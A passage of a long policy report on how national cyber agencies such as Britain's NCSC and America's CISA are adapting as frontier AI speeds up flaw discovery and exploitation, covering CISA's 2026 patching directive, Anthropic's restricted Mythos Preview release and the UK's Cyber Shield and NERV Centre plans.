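# How national cyber agencies should change their role as AI speeds up the finding and exploiting of software flaws

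## What national cyber agencies do and why AI puts their role in question

A national cyber agency is the government body responsible for protecting a country's computer networks from attack. Private companies and local bodies run most of the critical infrastructure (the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals, telecoms and banks), so the agencies work mainly through advice, warning and coordination. Britain has the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The United States has the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, have their own agencies.

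Much of the agencies' work concerns vulnerabilities, or flaws, which are weaknesses in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or method that uses a flaw to attack a system, and a patch is a software update that removes the flaw. Finding flaws and writing exploits used to require rare expertise. Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, now do both, and much faster than people did. Officials, former officials and researchers disagree about whether the agencies therefore need new powers, more staff or closer ties with the companies that build AI.

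### The agencies' usual work

Advice reaches the widest audience. The NCSC writes guidance for businesses, public bodies and individuals, and it promotes Cyber Essentials, a certificate for organisations that have basic protections. Its free Early Warning service alerts a narrower group, the organisations that sign up, to possible attacks on their networks. Agencies also issue joint warnings. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm' Driven by Tech Advances* reports that in August 2025 the NCSC and twelve allied agencies publicly linked three companies based in China to a global campaign against critical networks. CISA also scans organisations' internet-facing machines from outside, on request, and tells them which ones have known flaws.

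Agencies also help with coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes it only when a patch is ready or a deadline has passed. An agency can pass on the report when the finder cannot reach the maker, or when one flaw affects many makers' products. CISA requires each US federal civilian agency to publish a policy on how outsiders may report flaws in its internet-accessible systems.

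National cyber agencies also protect governments' own networks. In the United States, CISA protects federal civilian networks, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, protects classified and military ones.

When an attack succeeds, the agencies help limit the damage and restore service. The NCSC counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in its 2025 annual review, more than double the previous year's number. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a lecture that the agency managed over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that it believed states were behind about three quarters of them (summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). The NCSC leaves some breaches to private incident response companies, referring victims to about 40 that it has certified.

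### What the agencies can order

The NCSC began work in 2016, and the Queen formally opened it in February 2017. It combined parts of GCHQ with parts of MI5, the domestic security service. Robert Hannigan was GCHQ's director when the centre began. According to the preface to his 2019 paper, no earlier national centre had put government, intelligence agencies and the private sector in one organisation.

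The centre has no founding statute and operates under GCHQ's legal powers, set out in section 3 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*. The section gives GCHQ the functions of intercepting and interfering with communications, and of providing "advice and assistance" on matters such as the protection of information. Since 13 February 2017, an amendment has allowed GCHQ to give that advice to any organisation or person, or to the general public, where it thinks this appropriate. Nothing in the section allows GCHQ to order a company to install a patch.

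Horne regards this as an advantage. In *Oral evidence* to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee (2025), he told MPs that the NCSC does "not have any powers" and that he wanted to keep it that way. The head of a telecoms company had told him that he would bring two lawyers to any meeting with a regulator, and that the conversation would be much less open. Horne corrected himself a few minutes later, saying that the NCSC, as part of GCHQ, does have powers under intelligence law to find out what adversaries are doing. Those powers do not allow it to make a British firm fix a known flaw.

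In Britain, each industry's regulator handles enforcement. In telecoms, for example, Ofcom regulates and the NCSC gives expert advice, as their *Joint statement* set out while Parliament was considering a telecoms security law. Horne defended this arrangement to the MPs using the example of water companies. Their regulator fixes their prices for a period of years, which limits what they can invest, and a separate cyber regulator might demand spending that the price regulator had not allowed for. In *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (2026), NCC Group expects the bill to become law in early 2027. It would leave enforcement with the industry regulators, though ministers could direct some of them. In the UK government's example in *Power to direct regulators*, the NCSC's role is to assess that the threat has risen.

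The US Congress created CISA on 16 November 2018 through the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*, which renamed and reorganised a directorate of the Department of Homeland Security. Most of CISA's duties under the Act are to coordinate, assess, recommend and share information. It gives technical help to the owners of critical infrastructure "upon request". CISA's *Resources for Lawyers* explains that the agency normally documents each request, checks that it has the necessary consents, and uses standard agreements that it will not alter for individual clients.

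CISA can issue binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must obey but private companies need not. In 2021 it used one to set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used and that those agencies must fix by set dates. The agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

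On 10 June 2026, CISA updated these rules with a directive that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest (CISA, 2026). One reason CISA gave was AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time available to fix them. The directive does not bind anyone outside the federal government, but CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency "strongly encourages all partners" to do likewise, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports.

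In 2022 Congress made a partial exception by telling CISA to write a rule that would require certain organisations in critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. The rule would let CISA demand information from these organisations, but not repairs.

CISA can give orders to federal departments, and the NCSC can draw on the resources of an intelligence agency. These differences matter inside government, but to a private hospital or power company the two agencies look much alike, because both can urge it to install a patch but have no power to require it.

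### The life of one flaw

An example shows where these limits matter. Suppose a company sells a program called Gatehouse that lets hospital staff use their work computers from home. Years ago, one of the company's programmers forgot to limit the length of a user name. A stranger who enters a very long name, written in the right way, can take control of a hospital's server.

*Discovery.* On day 0 a researcher notices the missing check. The flaw is a zero-day, meaning the maker does not know of it and no patch exists. No agency is involved unless its own staff happen to be looking at Gatehouse. AI greatly shortens this step for criminals as well as researchers, because a model can read far more code than a person can.

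A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and agrees not to disclose it publicly for 90 days. If the maker does not reply, the NCSC or CISA can help the researcher reach it. An AI model can draft the report in minutes, but someone at the company still has to confirm that the flaw is real, so that person's queue grows as reports become easier to write.

The flaw receives a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The US government has long funded this public catalogue, and authorised software makers and security companies can assign the numbers. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counted 45% more new CVE entries in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026).

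*Patch.* The maker writes a fix, tests it on each version of Gatehouse that customers still run, and releases it on day 40 with a public notice. AI can help write the fix, but making sure it does not lock nurses out of their accounts takes longer. The agencies now send out alerts.

The patch also helps attackers. They can compare the old version of Gatehouse with the new one, see that the maker has added a length check, and work out from that how to exploit the flaw. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks, but a capable model can cut it to hours.

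*Installation.* The hospital has to find every server that runs Gatehouse, test the patch with its patient records system, and choose a night when staff can manage without remote access. It plans to finish on day 65. An agency can warn the hospital, or scan its systems and identify the exposed server, but hospital staff must do the work. AI shortens this step least. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly explains that AI speeds up attackers' work, such as reconnaissance and the search for flaws, while installing patches and coordinating a response often involve several teams and need care to avoid unintended damage.

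*Attack.* On day 48 criminals break into a first victim. CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue once it has evidence of the attack. Federal civilian agencies must then patch the flaw, and the June 2026 directive gives them as little as three days for the most dangerous ones. CISA sets no deadline for the hospital. On day 52 the criminals encrypt the hospital's files, and a national cyber agency can help it recover if it asks.

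The hospital lost 13 days before its planned repair, and the attack came only 12 days after the patch. If the researcher had found the flaw a month earlier, the result could easily have been the same, because the criminals started work when the patch came out. If criminals had found the flaw themselves, there would have been no patch and perhaps no warning.

Time to exploit is the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its first known use in an attack, so for Gatehouse it is eight days. The average across several flaws can be negative. If attackers use one flaw 40 days before its disclosure, and two others 5 and 14 days after theirs, the average is minus seven days. The security firm Mandiant estimated the same average in its 2026 report, down from 63 days in 2018, according to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative* (2026). This doesn't necessarily mean that attackers use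 most flaws before disclosure, since a few long-running zero-days can pull the average down, as one does in the example.

Other firms also find that the interval has shrunk. VulnCheck found that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, although the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from about 29% to 23%. Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its entry in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. The firms' figures are not comparable because they cover different flaws and measure the time to different events. The figures also do not separate the effect of AI from other causes.

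### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it did not plan to make generally available (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Over several weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model identified nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

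Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and organisations so that they could repair important software before others had similar tools. It reported the flaws it had described to the software's maintainers, and withheld the details of many others until a fix existed. It published a cryptographic hash of the withheld details, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but can later prove that Anthropic knew the details when it published the hash. A private company was running coordinated disclosure on a scale that the practice had not had to handle before. In October 2026 Anthropic widened access by opening its most capable models, with fewer restrictions on security work, to professionals who qualify for one of three tiers.

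The British government's first public response was advice. On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had found Mythos substantially more capable at attack than any model it had assessed before. They asked firms to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain Cyber Essentials certification and sign up to Early Warning, which they said were the same measures the government recommended against traditional threats.

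A week later, one of the two ministers, Jarvis (2026), went further in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*. He began with the familiar division of labour, in which government sets standards, shares intelligence and gives guidance, and organisations make their own decisions. But he also said, "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy." He promised national-scale AI defences that would find and fix flaws in the most critical networks autonomously, and invited AI companies to help build them. Repairing flaws in a power company's network, for example, would take government beyond its advisory role. He did not say who would run such a system or under what authority.

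In Washington, the argument began over access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the NSA was using the model but CISA did not have it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, and it was unclear why the agency lacked access. The civilian agency that banks and power companies turn to for priorities therefore could not test the tool that worried them. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked about CISA's position when Anthropic briefed them in May, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*. CISA got access around June, but Defense One (2026) then described a lack of parameters for using the model.

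CISA was also short of staff, having lost more than a third of its workforce. Andersen told Congress in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like". In 2025, when he ran its cybersecurity division, he had complained that the government kept giving the agency new problems, and he wanted it to master its core duties before taking on other good ideas, MeriTalk reported. Anyone proposing a larger role for CISA in responding to AI has to account for both the staff losses and the added work.

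### Five views of what should change

The proposals fall into five broad views:

- Agencies should keep their present role and do it faster, with quicker warnings, shorter deadlines and better tools for their own staff.
- Agencies should run AI defences themselves, including agentic defence, in which AI agents detect, block or repair on live systems with little or no human approval of each step.
- Agencies should work with AI developers before a model's wider release, through pre-release access, which means that a developer grants the government early use of the model for testing or defence.
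- Government should coordinate the repair of flaws found by AI, for instance through a clearinghouse, a central point that collects reports, checks and ranks them, and coordinates repair.
- Agencies need stronger laws behind them, so that companies have a duty to act where they now receive advice.

These views can be combined. An agency with early access to a model would know what to warn about, and a clearinghouse would be more useful if the companies that received its reports had to act on them. Parliament can strengthen the law without making the NCSC a regulator by giving the new powers to Ofcom and its counterparts. Horne's staff could then keep talking to companies without lawyers involved.

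## The view that agencies should keep their present role and do it faster

Supporters of this view think AI has made attackers faster without giving them fundamentally new ways to break in. They want agencies to keep advising, warning and coordinating, but with shorter deadlines and a clearer idea of what to fix first. The heads of the Five Eyes agencies jointly took this position in June 2026, and CISA has written it into an order and a strategy.

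### Why familiar precautions might still work

A criminal gang that uses AI still has to reach a machine, get in through a flaw or a stolen password, and move on to the systems worth attacking. Each familiar precaution blocks one of these steps, whether a person or a program attempts it. An exploit fails if the hospital it targets has already patched the flaw. A stolen password is of little use if logging in also requires a code from the owner's phone. The 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in OpenBSD was a mistake in ordinary code, the kind that a patch fixes.

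Zero-days are a harder case for this view because there is no patch to install. Supporters point to precautions that work even when the flaw is unknown. An organisation can connect fewer machines to the internet, divide its network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, watch for odd behaviour, and rehearse its recovery. These measures mostly limit the damage from a break-in, and they would matter more if AI leads to more zero-days.

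Supporters can also point out that the alternatives can take years, while a hospital can disconnect an old server this week. Congress told CISA in 2022 to write a rule on reporting incidents, and in June 2026 the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, still could not give a date for finishing it, according to CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026).

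### What the agencies ask of company leaders

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand centres, the NSA's cybersecurity director, and Andersen signed the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed what the industry anticipated and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

The officials addressed boards and executives more than technicians. They asked leaders to find out what risks their organisation faces and who is responsible for them, to put basic protections first, to give their security chiefs authority and resources, and to stay involved as the threat changes. They wrote that leaders needed to be confident that protections would work during a real attack, and that having them on paper was not enough.

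They then listed five practical actions:

- Connect fewer systems to the internet, and isolate those that do not need the connection.
- Install patches faster, with particular attention to operational systems that have long update cycles.
- Deal with old software that its maker no longer supports.
- Tighten control over who can log in to critical systems.
- Test the plan for responding to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

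The officials said these actions are "not new, but are now urgent". They also wanted software makers to ship safer products, and companies to use AI themselves to find flaws and notice unusual behaviour. They announced no new powers or services for their own agencies. An executive who had followed the NCSC's guidance for years would mainly have needed to act faster.

New Zealand's NCSC had already given more detailed advice. On 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), which consists largely of questions for senior leaders to put to their security teams. The questions include what the last practice exercise showed, what assurance the organisation has about its suppliers' systems, and how it would manage if it had to patch more often. The hospital in the Gatehouse example would manage badly, since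 it needed 25 days to install one patch.

On 18 June, New Zealand's NCSC published a second document, *Frontier AI* (2026), for network defenders. It advises them to assume that attackers will get in and to take systems off the internet where they can, especially administrators' login pages, old systems and the computers that control physical equipment.

The newest part of that guidance advises organisations that scan their own code with AI to give the tool only the access it needs, preferably in a test environment, and to check whether the service sends their source code to the vendor. Finding flaws this way helps only if an organisation can rule out false reports, rank the real flaws and fix them, so New Zealand's NCSC recommends continued spending on skilled people. Most of the other guidance would have been sound advice before frontier models existed.

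### Andersen's case for priorities and resilience

Andersen, who in 2025 wanted CISA to master its core duties before taking on new ones, puts as much weight on choosing what to fix as on speed. On 9 June 2026, he told an industry audience in Washington that CISA had so far told people to apply every patch as quickly as they could. He said that some patches and some systems matter less than others, and that if everything counts as equally important, "absolutely nothing's going to be important" (Defense One, *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says*).

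Andersen's reasons were that attackers can exploit flaws as soon as someone publishes them and that many organisations lack the resources to patch continuously. He added that CISA had been discussing the shrinking time to patch well before Anthropic's model appeared. In The Record's *CISA to transform how it assesses cyber vulnerabilities and risks, Andersen says*, he warned that an agency that refused to choose might have to explain to people why they had no phone service or clean drinking water.

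Andersen wanted to make similar choices inside companies. Under a 2013 executive order, the US government designates "Section 9" entities, organisations where a cyberattack could have catastrophic effects. Andersen thought the label had achieved little because officials congratulated companies on their status and asked few detailed questions. He would rather tell a company which of its functions makes it critical, identify the machines that run that function, and agree on a measurable level of resilience for them. At a large bank, for example, keeping the bulk payments system running matters far more than keeping any one branch open.

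Starks (2026) reports in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* that the agency had picked about 100 companies for these talks by 17 November. CISA still only gives advice in them.

Andersen's argument for resilience applies to outages of any cause. He spoke that same day, after a run of failures had grounded flights, stopped Microsoft's Outlook email service and slowed banks. CISA had found no sign that malicious activity caused the flight stoppage. In Starks's *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (2026), Andersen suggests that talk of an AI "vulnpocalypse", a flood of newly found flaws, has drawn attention away from resilience. He said people care whether water reaches their homes and food reaches the shops, whatever caused the interruption. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better off after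 a bad software update as well as after an attack, so money spent on that ability is not wasted if predictions about AI prove too gloomy.

These ideas shape *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, the ten-page strategy the agency published on 26 October 2026. "Defend" covers leading national cyber defence with states, local government and industry. "Harden" means concentrating on the most important infrastructure. "Prevail" means preparing to keep services running through an attack.

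CISA's new strategy largely reaffirms roles the agency already had, as Starks (2026) notes in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*. CISA's 2023 plan also had three pillars, on immediate threats, hardening and security at scale. The new strategy adds a timetable, under which CISA will start reviewing its services within 60 days, make changes over the following 180 days and report on progress after a year. Critics say budget cuts have left the agency short of people in many of the areas the strategy emphasises.

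A week later, on 2 November, Andersen sent CISA's leaders an internal memo with goals for the 2027 fiscal year. The agency would concentrate on risky dependencies between different kinds of infrastructure, on disrupting significant threats, and on reducing systemic vulnerabilities. Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, reports that Andersen told the leaders to keep these priorities in mind in every decision.

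The memo also covers what senior officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and CISA's own ability to respond. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, notes that the memo uses terms familiar from military and intelligence planning. The work on dependencies matters for any ranking of companies, because a small telecoms firm could be ranked too low if officials don't know that three hospitals and a power station rely on it.

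### How the June 2026 directive ranks flaws

CISA's binding operational directive of 10 June 2026 applies the same thinking to patches. For each flaw on each machine, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) requires a federal civilian agency to answer four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the machine from a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
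- Does a successful attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a CVE number. Each agency has to answer the first from its own records, so an agency that has lost track of its internet-facing machines cannot work out its deadlines. The directive therefore also requires agencies to tag those machines and confirm the list to CISA every quarter.

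The four answers can combine in 16 ways. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps coordinate the disclosure of flaws, lists the deadline for each in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. "Check" in the table means the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has broken in.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
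|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not in KEV | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Exposed, not in KEV | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not exposed, in KEV | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Exposed, in KEV | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

The final deadlines were less sweeping than early reports suggested. On 1 May, Raphael Satter of Reuters reported that officials were considering cutting the deadline for all flaws under active attack from an average of two or three weeks to three days. The directive sets a three-day deadline only where at least three of the four answers point to danger. When CISA analysed one large agency, 1% of the flaws fell into that class and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.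 Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA wanted a deadline that departments could meet, so it did not choose 24 hours, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

The 2021 directive was simpler. It gave agencies 14 days to fix newer flaws in the KEV catalogue and six months to fix older ones, as Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains. The deadlines did not depend on where the machine was.

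Under the new rules, a flaw can have a three-day patching deadline before anyone has used it in an attack. The Gatehouse flaw, for example, gives a stranger total control of an internet-facing server. Assuming an attacker could automate the whole attack, a federal agency would have had to install the patch by about day 43 if CISA had rated the flaw when the patch came out on day 40. The first attack came on day 48, and under the 2021 directive the time allowed for patching would have begun only after that.

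HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* explains that the check for earlier break-ins exists because a patch closes the way in but does not normally remove an intruder who is already inside. CISA's guidance gives staff two hours from the flaw's entry in the catalogue to decide whether this check is needed. They should save evidence from the machines' memory, apply the patch within a day and finish a report within 72 hours, according to Inside Privacy.

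Agencies had until 7 August to update their procedures, and they must start meeting the deadlines on 7 December 2026. CISA was already setting short deadlines in the autumn. DiMolfetta reported on Tuesday 27 October that CISA had given federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use (*CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, 2026).

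The directive exempts national security systems and some systems run by the military and intelligence agencies, and it binds contractors only if their contracts require it.

Some private firms will nevertheless have to comply. FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for certifying cloud services, has moved the date when its own new rules on flaws become compulsory from June 2027 to 7 December 2026, to match the directive. After 7 March 2027 it will withdraw certification from services that do not follow the rules. Cloud companies that sell to the government will therefore have to patch on roughly CISA's timetable, even though Congress has passed no new law, but hospitals and water companies will not.

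### An example with two flaws

Suppose a federal department learns of two software flaws. The first is in a document viewer on an archive server with no internet connection. If someone opens a malicious file, the attacker gains total control of the machine. This flaw scores 8.8 on the industry's usual 0-to-10 severity scale. The second is in the public website where citizens check their applications. It lets a stranger read a little of other people's data and scores only 5.3, but criminals are exploiting it with automated attacks.

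Under the directive, the department must fix the website flaw before the archive flaw, even though the archive flaw has the higher severity score. The website flaw is exposed, listed in the KEV catalogue and automatable, so the department has until Thursday to fix it. The archive flaw meets none of these criteria (it is not automatable because someone has to open the file), so it can wait for the server's next scheduled upgrade.

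These deadlines can change. If the department takes the website off the public internet, it has 14 days to repair the site. If criminals find a way to use the archive flaw and CISA adds it to the catalogue, the deadline for that flaw also becomes 14 days.

This ranking carries a risk because the directive treats a machine as "not exposed" if strangers cannot reach it from a public network, even when every computer in the office can. An intruder who enters through the website may then exploit the old flaw on an office server. Postponing the patch is reasonable for the archive in the example, which is properly isolated. It is riskier for a well-connected office server, but the directive allows the same delay.

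### The objection that the same advice has already failed

Agencies have recommended prompt patching for years, but critics can point out that little of it happens. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to fix one completely rose to 43 days. CISA officials cited these figures when they announced the directive.

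The figures are evidence against the view that better priorities are the answer. The KEV catalogue is already a free, public list of priorities that leaves out the great majority of known flaws, yet organisations left most of the work on it unfinished. The new directive allows at most 14 days to fix a KEV flaw, about a third of the time organisations typically took.

Supporters reply that defenders are not ignoring the advice. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of repairs, and Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. If defenders have too much work, permission to postpone some of it should help. Under the catalogue, an exploited flaw used to be equally urgent on a public website and on an internal machine, but the new directive separates the two cases. Butera said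 federal agencies had asked for this further ranking within the catalogue.

Others doubt that even the shorter list is manageable. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The 1% that CISA found at one agency may still mean urgent work every week, because the full list is very long. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers are using before CISA has listed them. Attackers made faster by AI would benefit most from those gaps.

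The supporters' best reply is that every other proposal also depends on this work. Even if an AI system finds a flaw and a clearinghouse passes on the report, a hospital still has to install the patch. This is a good reason to keep doing the basics, but a weaker one for relying on advice alone. Andersen himself says that many organisations lack the resources to patch continuously, and a better-ordered list would not give them more staff.

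Federal agencies will provide the first real test after 7 December. But they must follow the list, so even a good result wouldn't show how a hospital would respond when the same list is only advice. Those who want legal duties on companies doubt that a hospital would respond quickly enough.

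## The view that agencies should run AI defences themselves

Supporters of this view think that automated attacks leave too little time for people to read a warning and act on it, however quickly an agency sends it. They want the state to scan networks continuously and to supply AI agents that block attacks as they happen. Britain is the main example. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced the British plans in a lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, SecurityWeek reports.

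### Why advice might be too slow

The NCSC reasons that attackers with AI can cut the search for targets and flaws from weeks to minutes, which could overwhelm traditional defences, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Defenders can rarely move at that pace because they need other people's agreement. Ellis (2026) wrote in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that an attacker's model doesn't have to wait for next year's budget or for a "change advisory board", the committee that approves changes to an organisation's systems. His example of the defenders' pace is an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated its software.

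*UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the NCSC had not yet detected an attack by a fully autonomous AI system. By late November the NCSC was describing incidents that came close. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes its account of attackers using AI agents to try to find and exploit weaknesses across organisations' internet-facing services in quick succession. Some services went down, and the attackers got into some systems, where people occasionally took over from the agents.

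Companies can already buy automated defences, so the speed of attacks is a reason to automate but not, by itself, a reason to involve the state. The case for involving the state is that a national agency learns of attacks on many organisations, so it could pass what it learns from the first victim to the others within seconds. It could also protect a small water company that has no security team to build or supervise an automated defence.

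In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, disputes the premise and wants defenders to stop trying to fight AI with AI. He points out that WannaCry spread entirely by itself, to between 3 and 16 million computers, years before frontier models existed. Two months before the outbreak, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry used, so the usual advice to install updates would have worked for anyone who followed it. An AI agent, unlike WannaCry, can try a second way in when the first fails. But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited in November, which supports Hutchins.

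### Project DROMOS and the scanning of government systems

The government began with its own systems, where Project DROMOS uses frontier models to look for weaknesses. Officials planned it as a four-week pilot, then extended it to live government environments. There it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities", according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. A person still has to confirm that each issue is real.

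A month-long government pilot, which may have been the first stage of the same project, shows how such a search works. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a joint team from the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, led it with AISI. Intertek's *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026) explains that the teams scanned source code at nine government organisations and launched no simulated attacks on networks. They chose carefully what to scan and filtered out low-confidence findings so that human reviewers could concentrate on the rest. Confirmed flaws then joined the ordinary repair queue, according to the government's *When AI leaves the lab*. The pilot covered public code, and the second phase will add unpublished code and more departments and models.

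In the pilot, AI read code and reported what it found. Government staff ran the scans and decided what to do about the results. Private companies, many of them foreign, build the frontier models that such work depends on.

The state already scans far more widely with conventional tools. DIGIT reports that the technology department's vulnerability monitoring service continuously checks the internet-facing systems of 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of flaw, and has handled around 400 confirmed flaws a month. The government credits the service with cutting the median time to fix most kinds of flaw from 53 days to 32. It also reports an 84% improvement for flaws in the records that connect a web address to the right machine.

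*Government cuts cyber attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* measures those times from the alert to the owner's repair. The service is therefore some evidence that the state can speed up repairs without touching anyone's system. But 32 days would still have been too slow for the Gatehouse flaw, which criminals exploited eight days after the patch came out. A private company might also take less notice of the same alert, because it doesn't answer to ministers and Parliament as public bodies do.

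### The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre

The NCSC plans to identify flaws beyond government, "across our critical infrastructure and economy", through a £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, or NERV Centre. The centre would add AI to some of the NCSC's existing projects. Horne presented the plan with the agency's annual report on 3 November 2026.

The centre's announced job is to find flaws, which leaves the repairs to the owners. How much it can find will depend on the access owners give it. A scanner outside a hospital's network can detect an old version of Gatehouse on a server connected to the internet, but not an unpatched records system behind the firewall. To find that system, the NCSC would need the hospital to run a scanner inside its network or hand over a list of its software.

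Galbraith (2026) argues in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of the NERV Centre and of Cyber Shield, the other programme in the £130 million total, depends on execution as well as technology. For the NERV Centre, that means getting reports, such as lists of exposed servers, to someone at each company who has the authority to act on them.

### Cyber Shield

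Cyber Shield would go further, because its agents would work inside organisations' networks. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes it as a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". The first phase has £60 million of funding. The NCSC will supply the platform and threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), while security companies and open-source developers will build the agents. In this phase the agents will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks.

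The design the NCSC published in July pairs red agents, which probe an organisation's systems for weaknesses, with blue agents, which defend those systems in real time. The organisation keeps control of both. Computer Weekly reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, envisaged that the agents could work without necessarily needing human intervention.

Much of this remains a plan. The NCSC listed six functions that Cyber Shield will need and said that some would need "significant progress in research". Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* reports that agents are meant to identify flaws and threats first and progress towards automated repair later. Network defenders in government and critical sectors would test the system before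 the NCSC tried to turn it into something that companies could sell widely.

The timetable and the agents' duties have both changed. In May, GCHQ hoped to have the system running within five years, with agents that would "detect and flag" threats, according to The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026). The July plan had no timetable. By November, the first phase included blocking threats, which means agents would change a live network themselves instead of leaving the decision to a person.

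The NCSC has some experience of automatic blocking through its Protective DNS service, which stops public bodies' computers from reaching web addresses known to be malicious. The service is part of the Active Cyber Defence programme. Responding to the NCSC's 2025 review, Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI noted that the centre was exploring a second phase of the programme, and said the centre was doing what it could "within its limited mandate". Cyber Shield would extend that mandate less than its name suggests, because the NCSC would not take charge of anyone's network. A hospital, for example, would use a private supplier's agents on a platform provided by the state.

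### How the programmes could have helped the hospital

The Gatehouse example shows the difference between finding, blocking and repairing. The maker releases its patch on day 40. The hospital plans to finish installing it on day 65, but criminals encrypt the hospital's files on day 52.

With the NERV Centre in place, a scan might find the hospital's exposed server on day 41. The hospital could then move Gatehouse up its list, but it would still have to test and schedule the patch.

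A blue agent could act that same day without changing Gatehouse. Attackers can exploit the flaw only by entering a very long user name, so the agent could block any login with a user name over 100 characters. The criminals' attack fails, and staff keep working because no nurse has a user name that long. The hospital installs the patch on day 65 as planned.

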